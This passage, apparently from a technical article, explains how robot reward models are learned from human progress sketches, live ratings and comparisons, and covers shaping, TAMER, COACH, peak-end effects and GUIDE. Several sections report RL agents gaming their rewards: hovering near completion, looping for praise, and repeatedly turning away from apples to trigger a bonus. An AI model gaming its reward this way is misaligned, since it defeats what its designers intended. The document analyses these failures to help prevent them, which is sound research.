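| Expected future success (value) | V(s) | 0.3 | prefer actions that lead to higher values |
| Better or worse than usual (advantage) | A(s, a) | +0.2 | make the action more or less likely |

Here s is the robot's situation, a is the action it takes, and π is its policy, the rule by which it currently chooses actions. The value is the total reward that the robot can expect from now on:

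$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is for success, the value is the chance of success. Q(s, a) is the same expectation for a robot that takes action a now and then returns to its usual policy. The advantage compares the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

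The grasp raised the robot's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, so the grasp's advantage is 0.2. The same weak grasp by a skilled robot would have a negative advantage, because that robot usually does better.

Progress and value are easy to confuse. Progress measures what the robot has already done, while value depends on what will happen next, so progress can be high and value low when the robot has a weak grip. A reward sketch is meant to show progress, but an annotator who uses hindsight to lower the curve at a weak grip draws something closer to value. The annotation instructions should specify which to draw.

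The same confusion applies to the scores from automatic reward models. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that score a robot's situation with a single number, which stands for progress, the likelihood of success, value, or similarity to the goal, depending on the model. It also notes that a single image may not determine progress, because progress can depend on which steps the robot has completed or undone.

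### Why a robot may hover at 0.8

Cabi and colleagues asked annotators to rate progress, then used the reward model's predictions as the reward for each step. An agent trained this way maximizes the sum of its predicted progress over all steps, which can be a serious mistake if the episode ends when the task is complete.

Suppose the reward at each step is the progress so far. A robot that gains 0.1 of progress per step, finishes in 10 steps and stops earns 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5. A robot that holds the block just above the stack for 100 steps, at a progress of 0.8, earns 80, so training will favour it even though it never finishes.

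Rewarding changes in progress reverses the order. If both robots start at 0, the one that finishes gets a total reward of 1 and the one that hovers gets 0.8, however long it hovers. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, rewards changes for this reason. Once a bulb is in its socket it stays there, so a reward at every step for having it there would reward the robot for waiting until time ran out. Abramson and colleagues (2022) also used differences in utility when they trained agents on human feedback.

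The theory behind this is potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, and it can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not penalize it for steering away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe. An engineer can choose any function Φ of the situation, called a potential, and add

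$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from s to s′. The best policy stays the same, because along any trajectory the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the starting situation, which the robot can't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of extra reward that depends on such moves is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions about the task.

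The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) penalises a robot for staying at the same level of progress. With γ = 0.99, a robot that hovers at 0.8 receives 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8, or −0.008, at every step. If it hovered forever, these penalties would add up to −0.8 after discounting and cancel the reward it received for getting there. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Robo-Dopamine* that if the engineer leaves γ out of the difference but still discounts future rewards, the robot's discounted total is, apart from a constant, the same as if it received (1 − γ)Φ at every step. At γ = 0.99, that is equivalent to a reward of 1 per cent of its current progress for each step it hovers.

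The potential must also return to zero when the episode ends, as in *Event2Reward* (2026), which trains robots on predicted progress. Suppose the robot is at 0.8 and can try to place the block. It succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the block rolls off the table and progress falls to 0 for good. Ignoring discounting, there are three cases:

- If the robot is paid only for changes in progress, trying gains 0.2 or loses 0.8, so it is worth trying only if p is above 0.8.
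- If success also pays a reward of 1, trying gains 1.2 or loses 0.8, and the threshold falls to 0.4.
- If the potential also returns to zero at the end, the robot loses the 0.8 whatever it does, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

Only the last case matches what the engineer wants, which is as many finished stacks as possible.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect on three real-world tasks. Their full system succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 per cent for a version without policy-invariant shaping. They report that the robot in the weaker version learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there, as we would expect from the gambling example. But their guarantee covers only the shaping term. The system also treats a task as complete when its own reward model puts progress at 0.95 or higher, so a model that wrongly scores an unfinished task at 0.96 would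 still teach the robot to stop early.

Episodes of fixed length reduce the hovering problem even if the engineer sums the heights. In Cabi and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasted 200 steps unless the robot had to stop for safety, so finishing early did not cut off the reward. A robot that finishes in 10 steps and leaves the stack standing earns 5.5 in those steps and 190 in the rest, for a total of 195.5. A robot that climbs at the same speed to 0.8 and hovers there earns less, 157.2. Finishing sooner would raise the first robot's total further.

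Some of the excessive caution remains. With 100 steps left, a robot at 0.8 can gain 20 by finishing at once and lose 80 by knocking the block out of reach, so it should again try only if p is above 0.8. The remedy also requires a finished state that lasts, as a stack does, so it doesn't work for a task such as ringing a bell, where there is nothing to maintain afterwards.

### How TAMER and COACH read live feedback

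TAMER, which learns from a trainer's key presses, avoids summing altogether by taking the action with the highest predicted feedback Ĥ:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

This is the same as treating feedback as a reward with a discount factor of 0. It makes sense only if the trainer has already considered the action's consequences, because the program doesn't include them in its calculation. The feedback is therefore a judgement of the action's long-term value, even though the program handles it like an immediate reward.

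Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain that summing would be risky because people give more praise than criticism. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. These trainers included eight whose Tetris programs could not clear even 10 lines per game. A program that sums future rewards may therefore repeat a loop that earns net praise instead of going to the goal, which Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than the trainer ever gives for reaching the goal.

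Knox and Stone first tested this on reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER to play Mountain Car. With the discount factor γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. These people had trained a program that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to one that also considered future reward. So Knox and Stone had new trainers teach a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze, with γ already set to one of five values. The robot again did worse as γ rose, and 86.6 per cent of trainers created at least one positive circuit. Most trainers with γ at 0.99 or above adapted by giving more punishment than reward, but this was often not enough.

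In a further experiment, the robot returned to the start when it reached the goal, and the task continued. Performance was then generally high at every tested discount factor below 1. As with DeepMind's fixed-length episodes, reaching the goal no longer ended the reward.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that trainers give the advantage instead. They had people train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes it was bad (the dog crossed the green squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted path). In the third episode the dog always took the detour.

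| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the first step of the third | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised the step if they had seen the dog do worse before, and punished the same step if they had not. This is strong evidence that feedback doesn't depend only on the action. But the feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly either. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet it received the lowest average rating. Trainers seem to have compared the dog with both the behaviour they wanted and its past behaviour, and given it credit for improving.

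MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around the advantage reading. If the trainer gives feedback f to an action, the program changes the parameters θ of its policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

where α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. The program does not need to estimate how good the action is in absolute terms.

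The readings have different consequences when praise fades. Trainers often stop praising a behaviour once the learner has mastered it. Under the advantage reading this is correct, because an action that the learner always takes is no better than usual. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rapid rewards, and later gave it a single reward for staying still. The robot then moved forward, because the weaker praise had lowered TAMER's score for staying. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

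COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler behaviours. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

Advantages are also less troublesome than praise when a program adds them up over time. Under the learner's own policy, the expected advantage of its next action is always zero, because the better-than-average actions balance the worse ones. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH that credits feedback to earlier actions still converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The proof would not apply to a trainer who praises every step of a loop, because that praise does not equal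 the advantage.

Other experiments also provide evidence against treating feedback as a reward to be summed. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), people trained virtual animals in two experiments, one with isolated actions and one in which the animal learned over time. In both, a model in which people use feedback to comment on an action described their behaviour better than a model in which they expect the learner to maximize its reward.

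In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for shifts in raters' standards, using continuous ratings that 50 people gave to programs learning three games. The same person often gave very different ratings to similar stretches of play. Ji and Chen conclude that people expect more as training goes on, rewarding exploration early and penalizing it later. This is plausible, but their plots show only how similar the play was and how it was rated, not when each rating was given, so inattention or delayed reactions could produce much of the same variation.

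Audience research has found the opposite shift. In another passage that Mitchell quotes, Baggaley wrote that a weak moment in a popular programme gets a better rating than it would alone, and that a segment after very unpopular ones gets a worse rating. The virtual dog's detour, by contrast, was rated higher after bad behaviour. One possible reason is that the slider in the dog experiment returned to the middle before every rating, while a dial stays where the viewer leaves it. Viewers may also carry a mood from one scene to the next, whereas trainers are trying to tell a learner whether it has improved.

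For recorded robot episodes, "usual" probably means whatever the annotator has recently watched. Someone who has just sketched 50 clean demonstrations may rate a clumsy agent lower than someone who has just sketched 50 failures. Showing the episodes in random order would at least stop this from favouring one agent over another. A progress scale with a fixed top, such as DeepMind's green zone for success, should also be less vulnerable to this effect than a scale from bad to good.

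### Whether the moments add up to the verdict

Psychologists have collected moment-by-moment ratings and overall verdicts from the same people, and the sum of the ratings predicts the verdict poorly. The standard formula for pairwise comparisons, however, assumes that people judge an episode by the sum of its rewards. If they did, a good curve and an overall verdict would express the same preference.

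The best-known evidence comes from *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996). In this study, 154 patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, and 133 did so during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Afterwards, they rated the total pain of the procedure. These overall ratings tracked the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. For colonoscopy, the average of those two pain measures had a correlation of 0.67 with the overall rating. Duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with that rating, although the colonoscopies lasted from four minutes to more than an hour.

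Suppose patient A reports pain of 4, 6 and 8 in three successive minutes, and patient B reports 4, 6, 8, 5 and 2 over five minutes. B had the same pain as A plus two more painful minutes, so the total is 18 for A and 25 for B. But the average of the peak and final ratings is 8 for A and 5 for B, so B will probably remember the procedure as less painful than A will.

*Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomized trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the other patients. The effect is modest, and much smaller than the correlations might suggest.

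People even base choices on such memories. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed painful. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

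This is a problem for a reward model trained on comparisons. If people prefer B to A, and B is A plus two more minutes of mild pain, the model can fit that choice only by giving those two minutes a positive total reward. Similarly, a robot's reward model could learn to reward a slow, tidy movement after a crash for its own sake, and the robot might then add such a movement to every episode.

Pleasant experiences follow a similar pattern. Baumgartner, Sujan and Padgett (1997), in *Patterns of Affective Reactions to Advertisements*, had viewers rate their feelings continuously during television commercials and then judge each commercial as a whole. The overall judgements depended mainly on the peak and the final moments, and viewers preferred commercials whose curves rose towards the end. Averaging the curve would miss this preference, because a rising curve has the same average as the same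 curve reversed in time.

Engineers who test television pictures face the same question, because the quality of a digital broadcast varies from second to second. *Recency and Duration Neglect in Subjective Assessment of Television Picture Quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) found that a bad stretch lowered the overall score more if it came at the end of a clip, and that the worst moment affected the score more than the length of the fault did. But the end no longer had this extra effect when viewers also rated the picture continuously. Drawing a curve may therefore change the overall score that a person gives afterward, probably because it makes them attend to the early parts. A team that wants to compare curves with ordinary overall scores should collect the two from different people.

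In robotics, some of the weight people put on the end of an episode is justified. It is reasonable to judge a stacking episode mostly by its last second, because the aim was to have a stack at the end. Ignoring duration is harder to justify if the robot's time is expensive. The pain studies also don't establish how people judge robots, because an annotator watches the episode from outside, can replay it, and doesn't feel what happens in it.

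### Whether a dial measures opinion

The gap between moment-by-moment ratings and overall verdicts is also part of a long dispute about whether dial ratings measure what researchers say they do. Baggaley once had to stop a television producer from firing a presenter because of low moment-by-moment ratings. The ratings measured the presenter's appeal, but the producer thought they measured how well the presenter taught.

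Mitchell separates internal validity (whether the dial captures the opinions of the people holding it) from external validity (whether the results hold outside the test room). On internal validity, he examines a claim by Dan Schill and Rita Kirk, the communication researchers who helped bring dials to CNN's debate coverage. In 2009 they wrote that a large body of research had found strong reliability and validity, and cited 11 studies. Mitchell shows that in the first of these, Baggaley describes both as "open to question". In another, a 1940 test of the Program Analyzer, Schwerin calls the results encouraging but not conclusive. Mitchell accepts that the studies may show the method is not inherently unsound, but considers it a stretch to say they establish its validity.

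He also objects that a dial requires a stream of instant judgements. A voter may need to hear a whole argument and think about it before having an opinion worth recording. He cites the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who worked on the same radio project as Lazarsfeld. Adorno compared this kind of listening to ready-made pancake mix, because the listener stops thinking and only rates the taste.

Schill and Kirk had argued that critics mistake a dial group for an opinion poll, when nobody claims that a few dozen viewers represent the public. They also defended live graphs on television as democratic and as just one more piece of information. Mitchell's evidence against the live graphs is strong. He describes the British experiment with a false audience line and another by Fein and colleagues, in which a fake graph shifted viewers' ratings of the 1984 debate between Reagan and Mondale by about 36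 points. But these results don't show that a dial measures opinion inaccurately when the person using it sees no graph.

Later work gives better evidence for validity, though it doesn't answer Mitchell directly. *Debate Reaction Ideal Points* (Argyle, Argyle and colleagues, 2021) used an app in which viewers of the 2012 American presidential debates reacted positively or negatively to what the candidates said. The paper estimated each viewer's position on a scale from liberal to conservative from these reactions. The positions matched the viewers' vote choices and their own descriptions of their ideology, as a valid measure should.

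This is much stronger evidence for the accuracy of the totals than of the moment-to-moment readings. If a viewer pressed the positive button whenever her candidate spoke, without listening, her total would still place her accurately on the scale, but a speechwriter couldn't use her curve to learn which sentences worked. A reward curve has the same weakness if its average separates good episodes from bad ones but its rises and falls don't match what the robot did.

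### Which should count as the true preference

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) argues that the total utility of an experience should be calculated from how good or bad each moment was and how long it lasted. On this view, the patient with the longer colonoscopy suffered more, and is mistaken if they remember suffering less. The argument is strong for pain, because pain hurts at the time, even if the patient later forgets it.

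Adding the ratings leaves nothing out only if each rating includes everything that matters about its moment, which is a demanding condition. A live rating of a weak grip doesn't meet it, because the grip matters only through what happens later.

The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) against measuring the value of a life by adding up its moments, because that value depends on how the parts of the life are related. In his view, a success that grows out of an earlier failure is worth more than the same success arriving by luck. Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that he no longer thought a theory of well-being could consider only people's experience, because the goals they set for themselves matter too much.

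For most robot tasks, the verdict should take priority over the curve, because the owner wants a finished stack, and a failed attempt is worth little even if it looks good. An engineer can base the main reward on the verdict and use the curve as a potential, which guides learning without changing which policy is best. Errors in the curve may slow learning, but with enough training the robot can still reach that policy.

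How each moment feels should count when a person has to live through the trajectory. If a robot lifts a patient out of bed, ten seconds of pain are worse than five, even if the patient's verdict afterwards is the same. The patient should rate how each moment feels, not how far the lift has progressed, and the engineer should sum those ratings over the full duration. A separate verdict should record whether the patient ended up safely in the chair, because the robot could minimize pain by never starting the lift.

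## Fitting a reward model to human curves

A team can train a reward model to reproduce the heights that people drew, or only to put the moments of an episode in the same order. Learning the order is safer if annotators use the scale differently, but it doesn't determine how large each reward should be, which affects a robot's behaviour. None of the robot experiments below compared the two methods on the same sketches. The closest test used live ratings of computer games, where learning the order usually produced the better reward.

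### Heights or order

Regression trains the model on the heights themselves. If s(x) is the height an annotator drew for frame x and r(x) is the model's prediction, training minimizes the average of (r(x) − s(x))². If annotators use different heights for the same situation, the model learns to predict the average of those heights.

Cabi and colleagues trained on pairs of frames from the same episode instead. If the annotator drew frame x_q more than μ_s higher than frame x_t, the pair has the ranking loss

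$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + \mu_r\}$$

and otherwise the loss is zero. The team set μ_s to 0.2 and μ_r to 0.1. So if two heights in the sketch differ by more than 0.2, the model has to predict a difference of at least 0.1 in the same direction. This is a hinge loss, meaning that it is zero once the model meets the requirement and grows in proportion to the shortfall.

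Suppose the annotator drew 0.3 before a grasp and 0.6 after it, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.45. The drawn values differ by 0.3, which is enough to include the pair in the loss. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.1, or 0.15. It would fall to zero if the predictions changed to 0.45 and 0.55, for example. Regression would keep adjusting the model until it predicted 0.3 and 0.6.

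If a second annotator draws the same shape at half the height, 0.15 and 0.30, the difference of 0.15 is below the threshold, so the model learns nothing from this pair. The model never learns a wrong order from the second annotator, but it misses every change that the first would have drawn as 0.4 or less. The ranking loss is therefore only partly robust to differences in scale. Setting the threshold as a share of each annotator's usual range would probably help.

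Cabi and colleagues added another loss that does depend on the height. It separates successful frames, drawn above 0.85, from all the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 0.9 - r(x)\} & \text{if } s(x) > 0.85 \\ \max\{0,\; r(x) - 0.7\} & \text{if } s(x) < 0.85 \end{cases}$$

The total loss is the ranking loss plus 10 times this loss. An annotator who draws everything at half height gives a finished stack about 0.48 instead of 0.95, and training then pushes the prediction for that stack below 0.7. The green zone in the sketching tool should prevent this.

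If a few annotators ignore the green zone anyway, their labels distort the predictions less under the hinge loss than under regression, because the hinge loss favors the majority's labels. This helps only if the majority is right. Suppose two annotators draw a finished stack at 0.95 and a third draws an identical one at 0.48. Raising the prediction from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the loss on two frames and increases it on one, so the model predicts 0.9. Regression would predict the mean, 0.79.

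### What the order leaves open

Two models can have zero loss on both terms and still assign very different rewards. For example, a sketch might put a lost block at 0, a block held above the stack at 0.5 and a finished stack at 0.95. A model that predicts 0, 0.2 and 0.9 and one that predicts 0, 0.65 and 0.9 would both have zero loss.

But the difference matters because the robot then maximizes the sum of these predictions. With many steps left, a robot that keeps holding the block earns 0.2 per step under the first model and 0.65 under the second. If it tries to place the block, it earns 0.9 per step after a success and nothing after losing the block. Ignoring discounting, it should try if its chance of success is above 22 per cent under the first model and above 72 per cent under the second. The annotator's curve doesn't determine which model is right, because training discarded the heights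 between failure and success.

The ranking loss also never compares frames from different episodes. If a robot waves its gripper in the air for 20 seconds, a careful annotator draws a flat line near zero. No two frames on that line differ by more than 0.2, so the episode adds nothing to the ranking loss. The success loss requires only that the predictions stay below 0.7. A model that gave this waving a reward of 0.6 throughout would therefore have zero loss on the episode. This may have contributed to the falsely high rewards that the DeepMind team had to remove by sketching more episodes.

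### What the DeepMind robots achieved

The table gives the success rates of the final robots.

| Task | Sketched episodes | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | Objects never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green block | 894 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Lift the cloth | 585 | 74% | not tested | not tested |

These are good results for 2019, since the robots worked from camera images and handled objects of many shapes. But each block figure comes from only 10 starting positions. The 60 per cent for stacking is six stacks out of ten, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. The cloth figure is more reliable because it comes from 50 trials with random starts.

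Success took two or three rounds of sketching and retraining. In typical stacking episodes, the robot picked up the green block and dropped it after the first round, tried to stack it after the second, and succeeded after the third. The robot also had more recorded experience to learn from in later rounds, so better rewards explain only part of the improvement.

Cabi and colleagues kept the reward models fixed and varied the data and the learning algorithm. When a robot learned to lift blocks only from episodes of lifting, its success rate fell from 80 per cent to zero. When the algorithm predicted only the average future reward, instead of the whole distribution, the rate fell to 30 per cent. So sketches were good enough to train these robots, but the data and the algorithm also mattered a great deal. None of the experiments changed the type of feedback, so they don't show that sketches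 worked better than success labels or comparisons would have.

Members of the same group soon tried simpler labels. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used a simulated arm and labelled each step only as solved or unsolved. This removes the problem of scale, because annotators no longer have to agree on how high the curve should be at each step. The labels came from the simulator, so they contained no human errors.

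They also tested a method that used only labels of which episodes had succeeded and inferred when success occurred. It matched the method with step labels when given 181 to 371 successful episodes, depending on the task, compared with 16 to 47 episodes labelled step by step. On these tasks, labelling one episode in detail was worth roughly six to twelve episodes marked as successes. Whether the detailed labels are worthwhile depends on how much longer they take.

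### Sketches with fixed heights

Regression makes more sense if every height on the human's curve has a defined meaning. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. In another version, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks. One of the apples was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch.

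The team wanted the agent to learn about dangers without experiencing them. First, 20 contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, and a neural network was trained on their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any action. This network then generated imaginary episodes, including dangerous ones, and a contractor sketched rewards for 50-frame clips from these episodes.

The instructions told contractors to draw the curve at 0 if no apple was visible, 2.5 if one was far away, 5 if it was close and 10 only if it was very close. The curve had to drop straight to −10 as soon as the agent got too near the edge. Contractors also had to use the same height for the same distance in every video. The team divided these heights by 10 and trained the reward model on them with squared error.

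One contractor took eight hours to draw 500 sketches on episodes made from random actions. The team trained a reward model on these sketches and used it to generate 200 more episodes that it scored as especially good or bad. A contractor sketched these in two hours. Performance did not improve noticeably beyond about 250 sketches.

In the version with the cliff edge, the sketch-trained agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. An agent trained on the true rewards with a standard learning algorithm ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training from sketches involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, most of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena.

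Rahtz and colleagues compared their sketches with a simpler form of feedback. They trained another agent on three labels: "good" when it ate an apple, "unsafe" near a hazard and "neutral" otherwise. That agent barely managed to eat one apple, because the reward model had only about 10 examples of an apple being eaten in the 500 random episodes. A sketch also gives credit for approaching an apple, which happens far more often than eating one.

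This is evidence for dense feedback when success is rare, but it overstates the advantage of the curves themselves. The agent trained on them also received a programmed bonus, while the agent with simple labels learned without one. The sketches gave more reward for being closer to an apple, so an agent trained on them alone would have walked up to an apple and stayed there. To prevent this, the team gave the agent 100 points if the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This pattern was supposed to mean that the agent had eaten the apple and it had disappeared.

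The bonus also made the agent depend on exact heights. If the model predicted 0.65 next to an apple instead of 0.7, eating the apple earned no bonus. Rahtz and colleagues found that heights varied from sketch to sketch, mostly because distances were hard to judge in blurry generated video. The agent also learned to exploit the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the predicted reward collapsed, then looking back and repeating this.

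So even detailed instructions did not make the heights precise enough for a rule with a sharp threshold. But one of the team's checks would be useful in any sketching project. They trained a small model on all the sketches, reviewed those it fitted worst, and corrected any that contained mistakes. A person should decide whether a sketch is wrong, because a model may also fit a correct sketch badly if it shows something unusual.

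### Live ratings as rewards

Regression on live ratings must also account for reaction lag and unsteady hands. The largest experiment of this kind is *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 people with no training in the tasks rated agents that were learning three games. In Bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it searched a maze it could only partly see, and in Hide and Seek, it chased another player through a maze.

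Raters gave continuous ratings from −1 to 1 by moving the mouse pointer over a window, without clicking. The system shifted the ratings earlier by two seconds for Bowling and one second for the other games, based on trials with the researchers. It then added each rating to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learned by regression to predict the ratings, and its predictions replaced the person's ratings when the person stopped after about 10 minutes.

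Adding ratings to the reward risks creating the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found, in which an agent collects praise instead of finishing the task. The two maze games probably prevented this by deducting one point for every step and giving 10 points for reaching the target. The highest rating is 1, so even constant praise only cancels the deduction, and the agent gains nothing by wandering. Tasks without a step penalty would not have this protection.

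Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with two standard algorithms that learned only from the game's rewards, and with a modern version of TAMER. All methods did about equally well in Bowling. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without human ratings, and GUIDE matched that algorithm's performance in half the time.

GUIDE performed up to 50 per cent better than TAMER, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having raters use a continuous scale instead of separate positive and negative signals. GUIDE's agent also received the game's rewards and, unlike TAMER, planned for future rewards.

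Before the games, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating objects. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The strength of this relationship is unclear because the paper gives the correlation as 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Still, the follow-up study used the top 15 as its standard group of "good raters".

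### The same ratings as comparisons

Ji and Chen reused GUIDE's recorded ratings to test whether training a reward model on the order of the ratings (ranking) works better than training it on their values (regression). They left the live phase unchanged and replaced only the model that takes over when the person leaves. Each agent continued from where it had left off with its human rater, for 15 more minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. The study is therefore a fairly direct comparison of regression and ranking on the same human curves.

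Pref-GUIDE Individual slides a window of 10 ratings, or five seconds, along the sequence of ratings. Within each window, it compares every pair of moments and labels the one with the higher rating as preferred. If the two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the range, it labels the moments as equal. The reward model then learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as if a person had compared the two moments directly.

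Labeling two frames "equal" when the rater's curve has a similar height at both pushes the model's two predictions together. This is stricter than DeepMind's method, in which Cabi and colleagues let the model predict anything for such a pair. The stricter treatment is right if the agent did equally well at both moments, but wrong if the curve was level only because the rater's hand was resting.

Converting the ratings into pairs produces many labels but no new information. Ten minutes of ratings at two per second give 1,200 ratings and about 10,800 pairs less than five seconds apart. All of these pairs come from the same 1,200 ratings, which are strongly autocorrelated. The conversion also can't correct the lag. If a rater responds three seconds late and the system assumes one second, both moments in the pair are two seconds later than the behaviour the rater was judging.

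Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games when trained on ratings from the top 15 raters, but did slightly worse in Find Treasure when trained on ratings from all 50. Ranking therefore isn't always better, and it may suffer more from careless raters. A comparison discards the size of a difference, so a random twitch of the mouse that exceeds the 5 per cent limit counts as much as a strong reaction.

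Ji and Chen fixed this with a vote. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and used every model to compare every pair. If 30 models score moment A higher, 10 score B higher and 10 show no difference, A's label is (30 + 5)/50, or 0.7, because each tie counts as half a vote. They then trained a final model on these labels. Pref-GUIDE Voting, as this version is called, did best with both groups of raters. In the two maze games it beat an agent trained with a dense reward designed by experts, which GUIDE had treated as an upper limit.

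| Reward after the person leaves | Top 15 raters | All 50 raters |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE (regression) | below both ranking methods | slightly above Individual in Find Treasure |
| Pref-GUIDE Individual | above GUIDE in all three games | slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure |
| Pref-GUIDE Voting | best | best |

The success of voting is weaker evidence for ranking than it seems, because the voting model used far more data. Each GUIDE model learned from one person's 5 or 10 minutes of ratings, while the voting model drew on 50 people's, or more than eight hours for each maze game. To check whether the extra data alone explained the gain, Ji and Chen trained a single model on everyone's comparisons. It did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the maze games. They did not test the average of 50 regression models, which would have shown whether regression benefits as much as ranking from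 combining many people's ratings.

Ji and Chen also tested two changes to the design of the Individual version. Performance dropped when they compared moments from the whole session instead of a five-second window, and when they removed the "equal" label. Both tests used the top 15 raters, and all the results are averages over five training runs.

Ranking has another problem in games that end when the agent succeeds. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so adding 2 to every predicted reward changes none of the comparisons. But in Find Treasure, each extra step would then add 2 points and subtract 1, so the agent would score more by putting off the treasure until the last moment. Regression avoids this problem because it preserves the rater's zero. Ji and Chen's agents evidently learned to find the treasure, but a team that trains on comparisons has to set the zero point itself.

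### Whether the raters' standards drifted

Ji and Chen chose a short window because they believe raters become stricter as the agent improves. Their main evidence is a set of maps, one for each rater and game. An image-recognition network converted each short clip into a list of numbers, and t-SNE used these to arrange the clips on a flat map so that similar clips tend to lie close together. Each clip is coloured by its rating, and neighbouring clips often have very different ratings.

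The maps leave out when each rating was given. They also rely on a network that measures how alike the pictures look, which is the wrong kind of similarity because a good move in a maze can look almost the same as a bad one. For example, walking down a corridor is sensible the first time and pointless the third time. A rater who remembers the earlier visits should rate it differently, but on the map these correct ratings look inconsistent.

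Ji and Chen also show pairs of nearly identical clips, at least 100 steps apart, that one rater rated differently. Similar pairs from only a few seconds apart would make this better evidence of changing standards. If the ratings in those closer pairs differ just as much, the cause is noise or lag. If the difference grows steadily with the time between the clips, and the later rating is usually lower, the rater's standards have probably risen. The recorded ratings would be enough for this test.

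The window experiment is stronger evidence, because training on comparisons across a whole session produced a worse reward. But a short window removes any error that changes slowly, whatever its cause. If a rater rests the mouse too high for half a minute, two moments compared within a five-second window are both too high by the same amount, and the error cancels. So short windows help even if raters' standards never change.

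### Reward models in 2026

Two newer robot reward models learn to predict progress, but neither uses hand-drawn curves. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains its model on both the height of a progress curve and comparisons between episodes. It sets the height by elapsed time, so progress in a successful demonstration rises in a straight line to 1 at the end. Failed attempts have no such line, so the model learns from them only by comparison with better episodes. The team generates these comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a success with a failure, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards.

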